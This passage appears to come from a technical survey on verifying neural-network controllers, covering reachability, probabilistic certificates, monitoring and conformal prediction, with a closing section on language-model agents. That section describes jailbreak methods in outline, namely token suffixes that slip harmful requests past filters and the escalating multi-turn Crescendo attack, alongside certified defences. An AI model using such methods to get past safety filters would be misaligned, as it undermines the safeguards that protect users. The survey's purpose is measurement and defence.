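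Akinwande and colleagues identified the false specifications by sampling, and for Tora a short calculation confirms the result. The cart's position and velocity start near (−0.76, −0.44). Within five seconds they must reach a region with position between −0.1 and 0.2 and velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. The cart is on a frictionless spring, so without the rotating weight its position and velocity would trace a circle around the origin. An Euler step follows the tangent to that circle, so it moves the state outwards.

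If the step is the controller's period of half a second, each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The weight can change the velocity by at most 0.05 per step, too little to cancel this growth. After two steps, every trajectory is at least 0.97 from the origin and moving away, while every point in the goal region is within 0.93 of the origin. Before then, the position is below −0.7, which is also outside the goal region. The Euler version therefore misses the goal under any controller, so its failure is not evidence against the networks.

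Shortening the Euler step to 0.05 seconds would reduce the outward drift over five seconds to about 13%, but the verifier would have to cover 100 steps instead of 10.

Another choice is whether the controller acts continuously or at intervals. For example, suppose a plant's position x changes at a rate equal to the controller's output, which is −3x. If the output follows x continuously, the position decays smoothly to zero. If the controller updates once a second and holds its output in between, the position goes from x to x − 3x = −2x each second, so its distance from zero doubles. A proof for continuous feedback, such as one from immrax, therefore does not cover a controller that updates at intervals.

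### Replacing the camera with a generator

A camera-based controller receives an image, so a verifier needs a way to map the plant's state to that image, but no equation for this is known. The image of a car five metres ahead depends on the car's model, the weather and everything else on the road, and "all images that show a car five metres ahead" isn't a precise mathematical set. Geometric models of the camera work in simple scenes, but Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that they don't apply to complex ones.

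Cai and colleagues use a method that Sydney Katz and colleagues published in 2022, in which a conditional generative adversarial network stands in for the camera. Training such a network involves two competing parts. A generator produces an image from a state and a few latent variables, numbers that represent everything else about the scene. A second network learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. After training, the verifier needs only the generator. Connecting it to the controller gives a closed loop with a small number of inputs:

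x(t+1) = f(x(t), C(G(x(t), z(t)))).

Here G is the generator, C is the controller, and z(t) contains the latent variables at step t. The latent variables act as a disturbance, and the user chooses their range.

This kind of proof covers only the images that G can produce, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety in the real world. For example, if G never produces glare on the lens, a controller that has been proved safe could still misread the runway in glare.

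Their main example, an aircraft taxiing along a runway, also relies on several simplifications from earlier work by Katz and colleagues. The real camera images are 200 by 360 pixels in colour, but the controller receives them reduced to 8 by 16 pixels in grey. Katz and colleagues first trained a large convolutional generator, then replaced it with a smaller network that imitates it. None of these simplifications comes with a proven limit on how much the resulting images differ from the real ones.

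A narrow range for the latent variables can also severely restrict what a proof covers. In a second example, a braking system, Cai and colleagues let each of the four latent variables vary by only 0.01 either side of zero. The generator is designed for latent values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that four such values all fall within 0.01 of zero is about four in a billion, so the proof probably covers very little variation in how the scene looks at each distance.

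In another respect, the model allows too much variation. It has separate latent variables for each control step, so the scene can change between any two images, whereas real weather and lighting usually change little during a short run. This is again the difference between an unknown constant and a new disturbance at every step.

### Proving that the aircraft stays near the centreline

The taxiing aircraft moves at 5 metres per second. Its state is its sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. Once a second, the network estimates both from an image, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the estimate of p minus 0.44 times the estimate of θ.

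To verify the loop, Cai and colleagues divide the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they compute which cells the aircraft could be in after the next control step, and they compare three methods for doing this. The first, older method bounds the steering angle and the motion separately, which causes dependency loss. The second analyses the generator, controller and plant jointly, which avoids most of that loss, but it still rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. The third unrolls two steps before rounding.

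| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| Joint analysis, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Joint analysis, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The aircraft can start up to 10 metres from the centreline with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. In all three analyses, the computed set shrinks to an invariant set around the centreline within 26 seconds. This proves that, for the generated images, the aircraft settles near the centreline and stays there indefinitely.

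The tighter bounds matter more when the task leaves less margin. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step analysis could prove that the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of the centreline. With a less-trained controller that converged more slowly, both joint analyses succeeded where the older method failed.

The two-step analysis was more accurate but took 77 times as much computing time as the one-step analysis, for a system with only two state variables. Cai and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

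### Faster cameras make the proof harder

In the braking example, a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues divide these states into a 100 by 100 grid. The generator and controller contain convolutional layers, and a larger version also has the self-attention layers used in transformers.

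With 20 images a second, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. The cells cause this failure. In the slowest row, the car moves at most 0.3 metres per second, or 1.5 centimetres per control step. A car near the edge of its cell can cross into the next one, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable. At the following step, it assumes that the car could already be at the far edge of the new cell. The computed set therefore advances by a full 60-centimetre cell at every step and reaches the obstacle in about five seconds, while the real car would need more than three minutes.

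Unrolling three steps reduces this error, and so does taking images less often. The next table gives the number of cells in each category for the convolutional controller with three-step unrolling.

| Images per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

Running the controller at 5 images a second instead of 20 makes the car slightly less safe, with 154 more unsafe cells, but more than doubles the number of cells with a proof. A designer who needs a guarantee might reasonably accept the slower controller, just as they might accept a lower reward from a controller trained to be easier to verify.

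The transformer version gave similar results at 10 images a second, with 5,707 cells proved safe and 7.8% inconclusive. Its three-step analysis took about 3,600 hours of computing time, compared with 374 for the convolutional version.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect in the taxiing system. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 90% of cells at one image a second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. They then considered the limit in which the controller acts continuously. For each cell, they fitted a linear function of the state to the network's output and added an uncertainty range to cover the difference. A reachability tool could then analyze the aircraft and this simplified controller together, without rounding to whole cells at every control update. This raised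 the share to 84%.

The 84% is not yet fully proven, because the uncertainty ranges were estimated from sampled outputs. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm the ranges with the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but about 80% of the cells remained unresolved, even with a limit of 12 hours per cell for α,β-CROWN. In a few of the other cells, the verifiers found outputs about 5% beyond the estimated limits. Widening the ranges by 10% lowered the share only to 83%, but the wider ranges have not been fully proven either.

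### Bounding the error in the estimate

We can model the vision system's errors instead of the images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller receives x + e, where x is the true state and e is an unknown error within stated bounds. The proof then doesn't depend on the size of the vision network, and it covers any camera and network whose errors stay within the bounds.

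Their method computes a function V(x, t), the smallest safety margin that the worst errors and disturbances can force between time t and the end of the horizon. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign inside the unsafe region. At the end of the horizon, V equals l. Working backwards in small time steps of length δ,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), the smallest V(y, t + δ) over all states y that the loop can reach from x }.

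A state is safe if V is positive there at the start. As δ approaches zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name. Lin and colleagues find the worst error exactly for a simple steering rule. For a neural controller, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the action over all estimates the controller could receive in a given state.

The method avoids the wrapping effect because it stores V on a grid instead of enclosing a moving set in a new shape at every step. Lin and colleagues compared it with NNV on a robot that had to avoid one obstacle. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. But the grid limits the method to a few state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points and six need about a trillion. The values on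 the grid are also numerical approximations, and the computed sets include no margin for that error.

Lin and colleagues took the error bounds for a taxiing aircraft from images made with the flight simulator X-Plane. They ran the vision network on a test set, compared its estimates with the true states, and chose bounds that contained a given share of the errors. With the same controller, an aircraft starting on the centreline was safe for 20 seconds when the bounds covered 99.68% of the errors, but could leave the runway when they covered 99.7%. The safety result therefore depends on rare errors that make up about one in 5,000 of the test results.

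This controller uses the same steering rule that Cai and colleagues proved would return to the centreline. The two results don't contradict each other, because they rely on different vision networks and different assumptions about images. The generator may never produce the images that cause the largest errors. Lin and colleagues also allow the worst error to persist for the whole run, which is pessimistic if large errors are isolated events but realistic if low sun or a shadow misleads the camera for many seconds.

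The analysis can help designers choose a better controller. Lin and colleagues varied the two steering gains and found combinations that kept the aircraft on the runway at 99.7% coverage. When the controller reacted too strongly to the sideways estimate, the aircraft overcorrected if the estimate was wrong. Reacting too strongly to the heading estimate let the aircraft drift away while it appeared to be aligned.

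Lin and colleagues also studied a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. They worked out when the growing error could first make a collision unavoidable, and used this to derive a rule for turning the lights on just in time.

Random testing missed many of the rover's unsafe states. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid point, and the results had already settled after 1,000. The toy cart shows why more runs may not help. If it starts at 2.05, a steady outward wind of 0.1 carries it off the ledge. But if the wind at each step is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance that the cart goes off the ledge is less than two in a million, because it would need strong outward gusts many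 times in a row.

### Getting the bounds from data

If engineers choose a large disturbance bound, the proof may fail or the system may really be unsafe within that bound, but if they choose a small one, real disturbances may exceed it. Measurements can help, but they support only a statistical claim about the bound, while the proof treats the bound as certain. For example, if 3,000 independent measurements contain no error above a certain size, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one error in 1,000 exceeds that size, but we can't conclude that none does.

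The measurements also have to come from the conditions the proof covers. Suppose engineers use a growth factor of 1.2 for the toy cart when the true factor is 1.3, and compare their predictions with recorded motion. If every recording comes from within 0.5 of the mark, the largest error they see is 0.05, no matter how much data they collect. They add a disturbance of that size to the model and prove the cart safe from any start within 2.25 of the mark, but the true limit is 1.67.

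Simulated images have a similar weakness, because a real camera may produce larger or more frequent errors. Lin and colleagues calculated their 99.68% coverage on test images from X-Plane. Even if that figure held for a real camera, about one error in 300 would fall outside the bounds. Such an error might not cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply once it occurred. An analysis can account for rare errors by assigning probabilities to disturbances, and its guarantee then becomes a bound on the probability of failure.

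ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could run their network on any input, which made their estimation problem much easier. Some of their sampled bounds were still too narrow, and a verifier found the exceptions. A physical plant or a real camera usually has no complete description against which a verifier could check the bounds.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the spacing between numbers of that size is 8, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. A graphics processor and an onboard computer may order their sums differently, so the same weights can give slightly different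 outputs. Engineers often also convert the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save memory and time, which introduces larger differences.

If the difference has a proven bound, a closed-loop proof can treat it as one more disturbance. For the toy cart, an error of up to ε in the push reduces the limit of the largest invariant set from 2.5 to 2.5 − 5ε. Storing the push as an 8-bit number between −0.5 and 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.002, so the limit falls only to 2.49.

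The effect can be much larger when the network chooses between separate actions. If two of ACAS Xu's advisories have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change a left turn to a right turn. The next input then comes from a different flight path, and the paths of the original and deployed systems can move far apart. A verifier therefore has to follow both advisories whenever their scores differ by less than the possible rounding error. Each near-tie adds a branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

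## Bounds on the probability of failure over many steps

A worst-case proof covers every disturbance in a stated set, however unlikely. Engineers who know how likely the disturbances are can instead bound the probability that the agent fails at any point within the horizon. Adding up the estimated risk of each step gives such a bound, but it is often too loose to be useful.

### Adding up the risk of each step

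Suppose the probability of failure at each single step is at most δ. The probability of at least one failure in T steps is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(failure within T steps) ≤ Tδ.

This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and each has probability exactly δ, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ. The table uses δ = 0.0001.

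| Steps | Union bound | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

At 10,000 steps the union bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 1% over the same number of steps requires a per-step failure probability δ of one in a million.

No better bound follows from the per-step failure probability δ alone. An agent that fails exactly once in every run, at a uniformly random step out of 10,000, has a failure probability of 0.0001 at each step. The per-step probability is the same if one run in 10,000 has a broken sensor and fails at every step while all the others are perfect, but then only 0.01% of runs fail.

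The formula for independent failures also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure if the next step has at most a δ probability of failing after every possible failure-free history. This assumption is strong for a learned agent, because the agent's history determines which states it is in.

Safety filters that approve each action with a small chance of error are unsuitable for long horizons because the statistical error builds up at each state, as Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*.

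### When the agent's mistakes change its inputs

An estimate of δ comes from a set of test states. After a mistake, the agent may be in a state unlike any of them, where its error rate is much higher.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's states and actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on those recordings. Suppose the trained network disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and that each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the network's expected total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and that on some tasks the excess does grow quadratically with T.

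The extra factor of T arises when the network can't recover from a mistake. The network makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, all T − t + 1 steps from t onward are bad, and summing over t gives an expected number of bad steps of about εT²/2. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the sum is about 48 bad steps per run. A network that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1.

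Recovery can also be partial. Suppose a network continues the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … from its own previous output, and gets the next digit wrong 1% of the time. One mistake puts it out of phase, and every digit is then wrong until a second mistake puts it back. Over 100 digits it makes 29 errors on average, but it would average only one if it were always given the correct previous digit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a general formula for this kind of growth from earlier work by Kääriäinen.

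Their own remedy, DAgger, collects training data from the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a network on the expert's runs.
2. Let the network act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With the toy cart, an expert can undo a bad push only if the cart is still within 2.5 of the mark. Beyond that, u is as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation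 Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to query the expert gives no advantage over behaviour cloning.

### How much data a long horizon needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning often needs far fewer demonstrations for long tasks than people had inferred for many years from the T² result. The finding applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the network gives less probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost grows only in proportion to T, and it doesn't grow with T at all if the total cost of a run has a fixed limit.

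Suppose a learner chooses a policy that matches every action in n demonstrations, from a finite set of candidates that includes the expert's policy. A candidate that would choose a different action from the expert at some step in a fraction p of the expert's runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Enough demonstrations will therefore almost certainly rule out every candidate with a large p. The chosen policy sees the same states as the expert would until it first chooses a different action, so it departs from the expert in only a fraction p of its own runs too. Because p is measured over whole runs, it already includes the effect of the horizon.

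Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a network about which only the per-step error ε is known. Foster and colleagues' result also requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the same network act at every step. Quadratic growth can return if each step has a separate network or if the expert acts at random.

Continuous actions cause a different problem, because a network that outputs a steering angle never matches the expert exactly and so departs from the expert's path at the first step of every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the plant is stable both without a controller and under the expert's control. The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which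 plant it is controlling, and copying one expert's feedback destabilizes the other expert's plant.

The result applies to smooth, deterministic networks, with or without random noise that is the same in every state. In simulation, networks that commit to several actions at a time did much better on a plant built to be difficult. Applying no control also did much better, because the plant settles by itself. If the plant may be unstable, as in the toy cart example, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in the worst case. But plain behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilizes the plant and the demonstrations cover enough different states.

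These bounds describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and its shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon. A designer can't tell from the per-step error alone whether the shortfall will grow with the horizon on their task.

### Functions that fall on average

If the plant's equations and the distribution of the disturbances are known, a verifier can bound the probability of failure without adding up the failure probabilities of each step. It needs a nonnegative function V whose expected value after one step is never higher than its current value. The values of V along a run then form a supermartingale.

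A gambler in a casino is a familiar example. If no bet is in her favour and she starts with 1 euro, the probability that she ever has 20 euros is at most 1/20, however long she plays. In general, for any level λ,

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x(0))/λ.

This is Ville's inequality. It holds because the average of V over all runs is still at most V(x(0)) if we stop each run as soon as V reaches λ, and the runs that reached λ contribute at least λ times their probability to that average.

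If V is at least λ in every unsafe state, the inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching one, and the bound does not depend on the number of steps. As with a Lyapunov function, the verifier has to check only one step from every state.

### A worked example

Within 1 of the mark, the toy cart's next position is 0.7 times its present one. Add a random wind with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, independent at each step:

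x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + w(t).

The cart starts at 0.1, and the question is how likely it is to reach a distance of 1 within T steps.

Try V = x². Because the wind has mean zero, the expected value of x² after one step is 0.49x² + 0.05² = 0.49x² + 0.0025. This is below x² when the cart is more than 0.07 from the mark, but close to the mark the wind makes x² rise on average. It never rises by more than 0.0025, so we can subtract that amount at every step from an allowance set aside at the start:

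V(x, t) = x² + 0.0025(T − t).

This function never rises on average. It starts at 0.01 + 0.0025T, and it is at least 1 whenever the cart is at a distance of 1 or more, so

P(|x| reaches 1 within T steps) ≤ 0.01 + 0.0025T.

For 100 steps the bound is 26%, and from 396 steps on it is at least 100%, so it is useless. If the wind has a normal distribution, the true probability that the cart reaches a distance of 1 within 100 steps is below 10⁻⁴⁰, because the standard deviation of its position settles at 0.07, which puts that distance 14 standard deviations away.

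The bound is so weak because, with x², it depends only on the wind's standard deviation, and other winds with the same standard deviation are far more dangerous. Suppose the wind is usually zero but, with probability 0.22% per step, blows the cart 1.07 to the left or right. The cart then reaches a distance of 1 within 100 steps in about 20% of runs, so 26% is quite close to the best possible bound for a wind when only its standard deviation is known.

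If the wind is normally distributed, a steeper function gives a much smaller bound. The expected value of exp(90x²) rises by at most 0.66 per step, and the same reasoning gives a bound of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for 100 steps. As with invariant sets, most of the difficulty is in finding a good function.

The allowance for T is unavoidable because normally distributed wind has no maximum strength. Given enough time, the cart is certain to reach a distance of 1 from the mark, though this would take an extremely long time. If the wind never exceeded 0.15, the positions within 0.5 of the mark would be an invariant set, and the cart would never reach a distance of 1.

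### Certificates for neural controllers

As with Lyapunov functions, V is usually a second network that researchers train and then verify. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected value of V to fall by at least ε per step outside a target region. If V meets this condition, the system reaches the region with probability 1, in at most V(x(0))/ε steps on average. The paper verifies two systems, an inverted pendulum with noise and a simple linear plant with limits on its input. Each has two state variables and a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. The proof does not bound the probability that the system enters an unsafe state before it reaches the region.

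Žikelić and colleagues added that limit with the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the system reaches its target before any unsafe state with probability at least p, V must satisfy:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere, and V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V falls by at least ε at each step.

By Ville's inequality, V rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. In all other runs, the steady fall in V brings the system to the target. The guarantee has no time limit, but it does not cover what happens after the system reaches the target.

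The table gives the highest probability they could verify on each task within three hours. For comparison, they trained the older kind of certificate and worked out what it implied about unsafe states.

| System | Older certificate | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

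These are lower bounds on the probability of safety, so the controllers may be much safer. But a bound of 92.1% still allows the pendulum to fail in up to about one run in 13.

High probabilities were hard to prove because the verifier computes the expected fall in V at the points of a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant of V to cover the states in between. A larger constant requires a finer grid. If a starting state and an unsafe state are a distance of 1 apart, V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) over that distance. For p = 99.9999%, the rise is 999,999, which typically requires a grid spacing below a millionth. With two state variables, that means about a trillion points per unit of area.

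In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Together with a better method for computing Lipschitz constants, this let them verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

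More recent work extends the certificates to other systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate together for continuous-time systems. For plants with polynomial equations, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate depend on time, as the allowance did in the worked example.

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less. If the agent earns a reward only in the goal region, this value rises on average as the agent approaches the goal, so a constant minus the value falls. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, this difference is a valid certificate if the policy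 meets its specification with probability 1. The paper tests this on a small grid world, where the value function can be computed exactly. A value network from ordinary training is only approximate, so a verifier would still have to check it.

### Watching for a broken certificate

The expected fall in V depends on the assumed plant and the assumed noise. If either is wrong, V may rise on average in the real system, and the probability bound no longer holds. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that check for such an average rise during operation (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, 2026). Because V has to fall only on average, a single rise doesn't prove that an assumption is wrong, so the monitor has to gather evidence over many steps.

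The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy makes money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system operates.

The limit does not apply to missed violations. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller's input by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Three versions of the monitor raised alarms in 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When they weakened the input by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, but typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. Such a monitor would be too slow for a system that could crash within a few hundred steps. However, a system with a broken certificate may still be safe,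 just without a proof.

### Testing whole runs

Another way to bound the probability of failure is to run the complete system many times and count the runs that fail. This needs no equations for the plant and no certificate. If a fraction q of all runs fail, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − q)ᴺ. For N = 3,000 and q = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails.

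*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) covers the general case, in which k of the N runs fail. The probability of a safe run then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 3,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.1% if none fail and about 0.26% if three fail.

When complete runs are tested, the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because each run counts as one observation. The agent is also tested in the states it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Testing individual steps has neither advantage and requires just as many steps. The union bound limits the probability of failure over 10,000 steps to 0.1% only if the per-step failure probability δ is at most one in ten million. Showing this takes 30 million independent steps without a failure, the same number of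 steps as in 3,000 complete runs.

The result applies only to the tested horizon and to the distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the tests. Engineers who change the controller after seeing a failure need new runs, because the old ones tested a different controller.

Failures can be possible even when their measured rate is very low. Many of Bak and Tran's batches of 1.5 million random ACAS Xu encounters had no collisions. Such a batch supports a 95% upper limit of two collisions per million encounters, but their backward search showed that collisions were possible. Testing also becomes impractical for very small probabilities, since a limit of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

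### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a number from each run, such as the largest error that a model of the plant made during the run, rather than only whether the run failed. Suppose engineers record this error in 19 runs and take the highest value. If a new run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new one exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/20. In general, for n runs and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the recorded value with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

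The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run generally are not, because each state depends on the one before. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs a score for the whole run. If engineers instead set a separate threshold for each of 100 steps and combined them with the union bound, each step could have a failure rate of at most 0.05%, which would require at least 1,999 runs instead of 19.

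The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set can make the threshold so low that more than one new run in ten will exceed it. The chance of recording such a set is 14%.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction on recorded runs to tune a robot's safety filter. The filter predicts whether a planned sequence of actions will spill a bottle, and switches to a fallback controller if the predicted risk is too high. If the recorded runs and the new ones are exchangeable, the probability that the filter accepts a sequence that causes a spill is at most a chosen level α.

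Exchangeability is hard to maintain in a closed loop. Engineers record runs with one controller, use them to set an error bound, and then design a new controller that relies on the bound. The new controller visits different states, where the errors may be larger. Ross and Bagnell found the same problem in imitation learning. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier controllers of this kind lost their safety guarantee for this reason. They instead change the controller gradually. Before each update, they calculate how far the change could shift the trajectories and enlarge the error bound to allow for it.

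Other road users can make the shift worse, because they react to the controller. If a car relies more on its predictions and drives closer to pedestrians, the pedestrians may behave differently from those in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) recalibrates repeatedly on data from the controller in use, until the predictions and the behaviour settle. The surroundings can also change independently of the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and visibility among the possible causes, and notes that a guarantee calibrated under the old conditions may then fail.

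If engineers knew how much more likely each kind of run had become, they could correct for the change by reweighting the old runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these corrections have seen limited practical use because the likelihood ratios are hard to calculate, especially for data with many dimensions, such as camera images.

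## Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model is also a closed loop. The model writes text, and some of that text consists of tool calls, which are instructions to programs that search the web, edit files or send messages. The results become part of the model's next input. As with other controllers, an early mistake changes the later inputs, and small risks add up over many steps. But most of the proof methods don't carry over, because they need things that this setting lacks:

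- There are no plant equations. The plant consists of websites, computer systems and people, and nobody can write down how a person will answer an email.
- The state space has no useful bounds. The state includes the whole conversation and every file the agent can change. Boxes don't help either, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.
- There is no formal specification of harm. The toy cart is unsafe beyond a distance of 10, but "helps someone commit fraud" has no such definition, so researchers usually rely on keyword lists or on another language model as a judge.
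- Verifiers can't handle networks of this size. Even small chat models have billions of parameters, far more than the largest networks in VNN-COMP.

### Certifying one response

Even a single response takes many network evaluations. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a program picks one at random, and the model runs again with that token added. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

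Early certificates for language models covered the prompt. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by appending a string of meaningless tokens. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on every version. If the added string has at most d tokens, one version is the original request, so the filter catches it whenever it would have caught the request alone. The guarantee doesn't cover a request that the attacker rewords. It is also limited to single inputs, as Liu, Chong and colleagues point out in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026).

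Newer methods bound the probability of a harmful response. The model's token probabilities are known, so a verifier can add up the probabilities of the responses it has classified and treat the rest as unknown. If 90% of the probability belongs to safe responses, 3% to harmful ones and 7% to unexplored ones, the probability of harm is between 3% and 10%. *BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds for one prompt at a time, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also estimates the share of risky prompts in each task from a sample of 300. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test were risky for each of five models.

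Random sampling rarely finds harmful responses from a well-trained model, so the lower bound from sampling on their probability is usually zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gets a higher lower bound by steering generation towards harmful text. This helps show that a model is unsafe, but a proof of safety needs a low upper bound.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that extending such estimates to a conversation requires a model of how the user responds. The user is part of the plant, the system the agent acts on, and a model of it is again missing.

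### Certifying a conversation

Liu and colleagues combine bounds for single turns into a bound for many turns. If the next turn from any safe state is safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does within stated limits, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is about 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50.

To improve on it, they sort conversation states into clusters and bound the risk of staying in a cluster separately from the risk of moving to another. The table compares their bound for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the model's performance against Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

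| Turns | Certified probability of staying safe | Safe conversations in the Crescendo test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 13% | 38% |
| 15 | 5% | 28% |
| 20 | 2% | 22% |

The bounds were higher for GPT-4o, at 55% after five turns and 32% after ten. They formally cover only attackers who change up to five characters of a reference message. Crescendo is not such an attack, so its results are not evidence for or against the certificate.

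The word "certified" is also too strong. The bound requires the worst case over all safe states, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, using clusters found from 500 safe conversations. Even if all 100 samples were safe, the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of staying safe for one turn would be only 97%, which gives about 55% over 20 turns.

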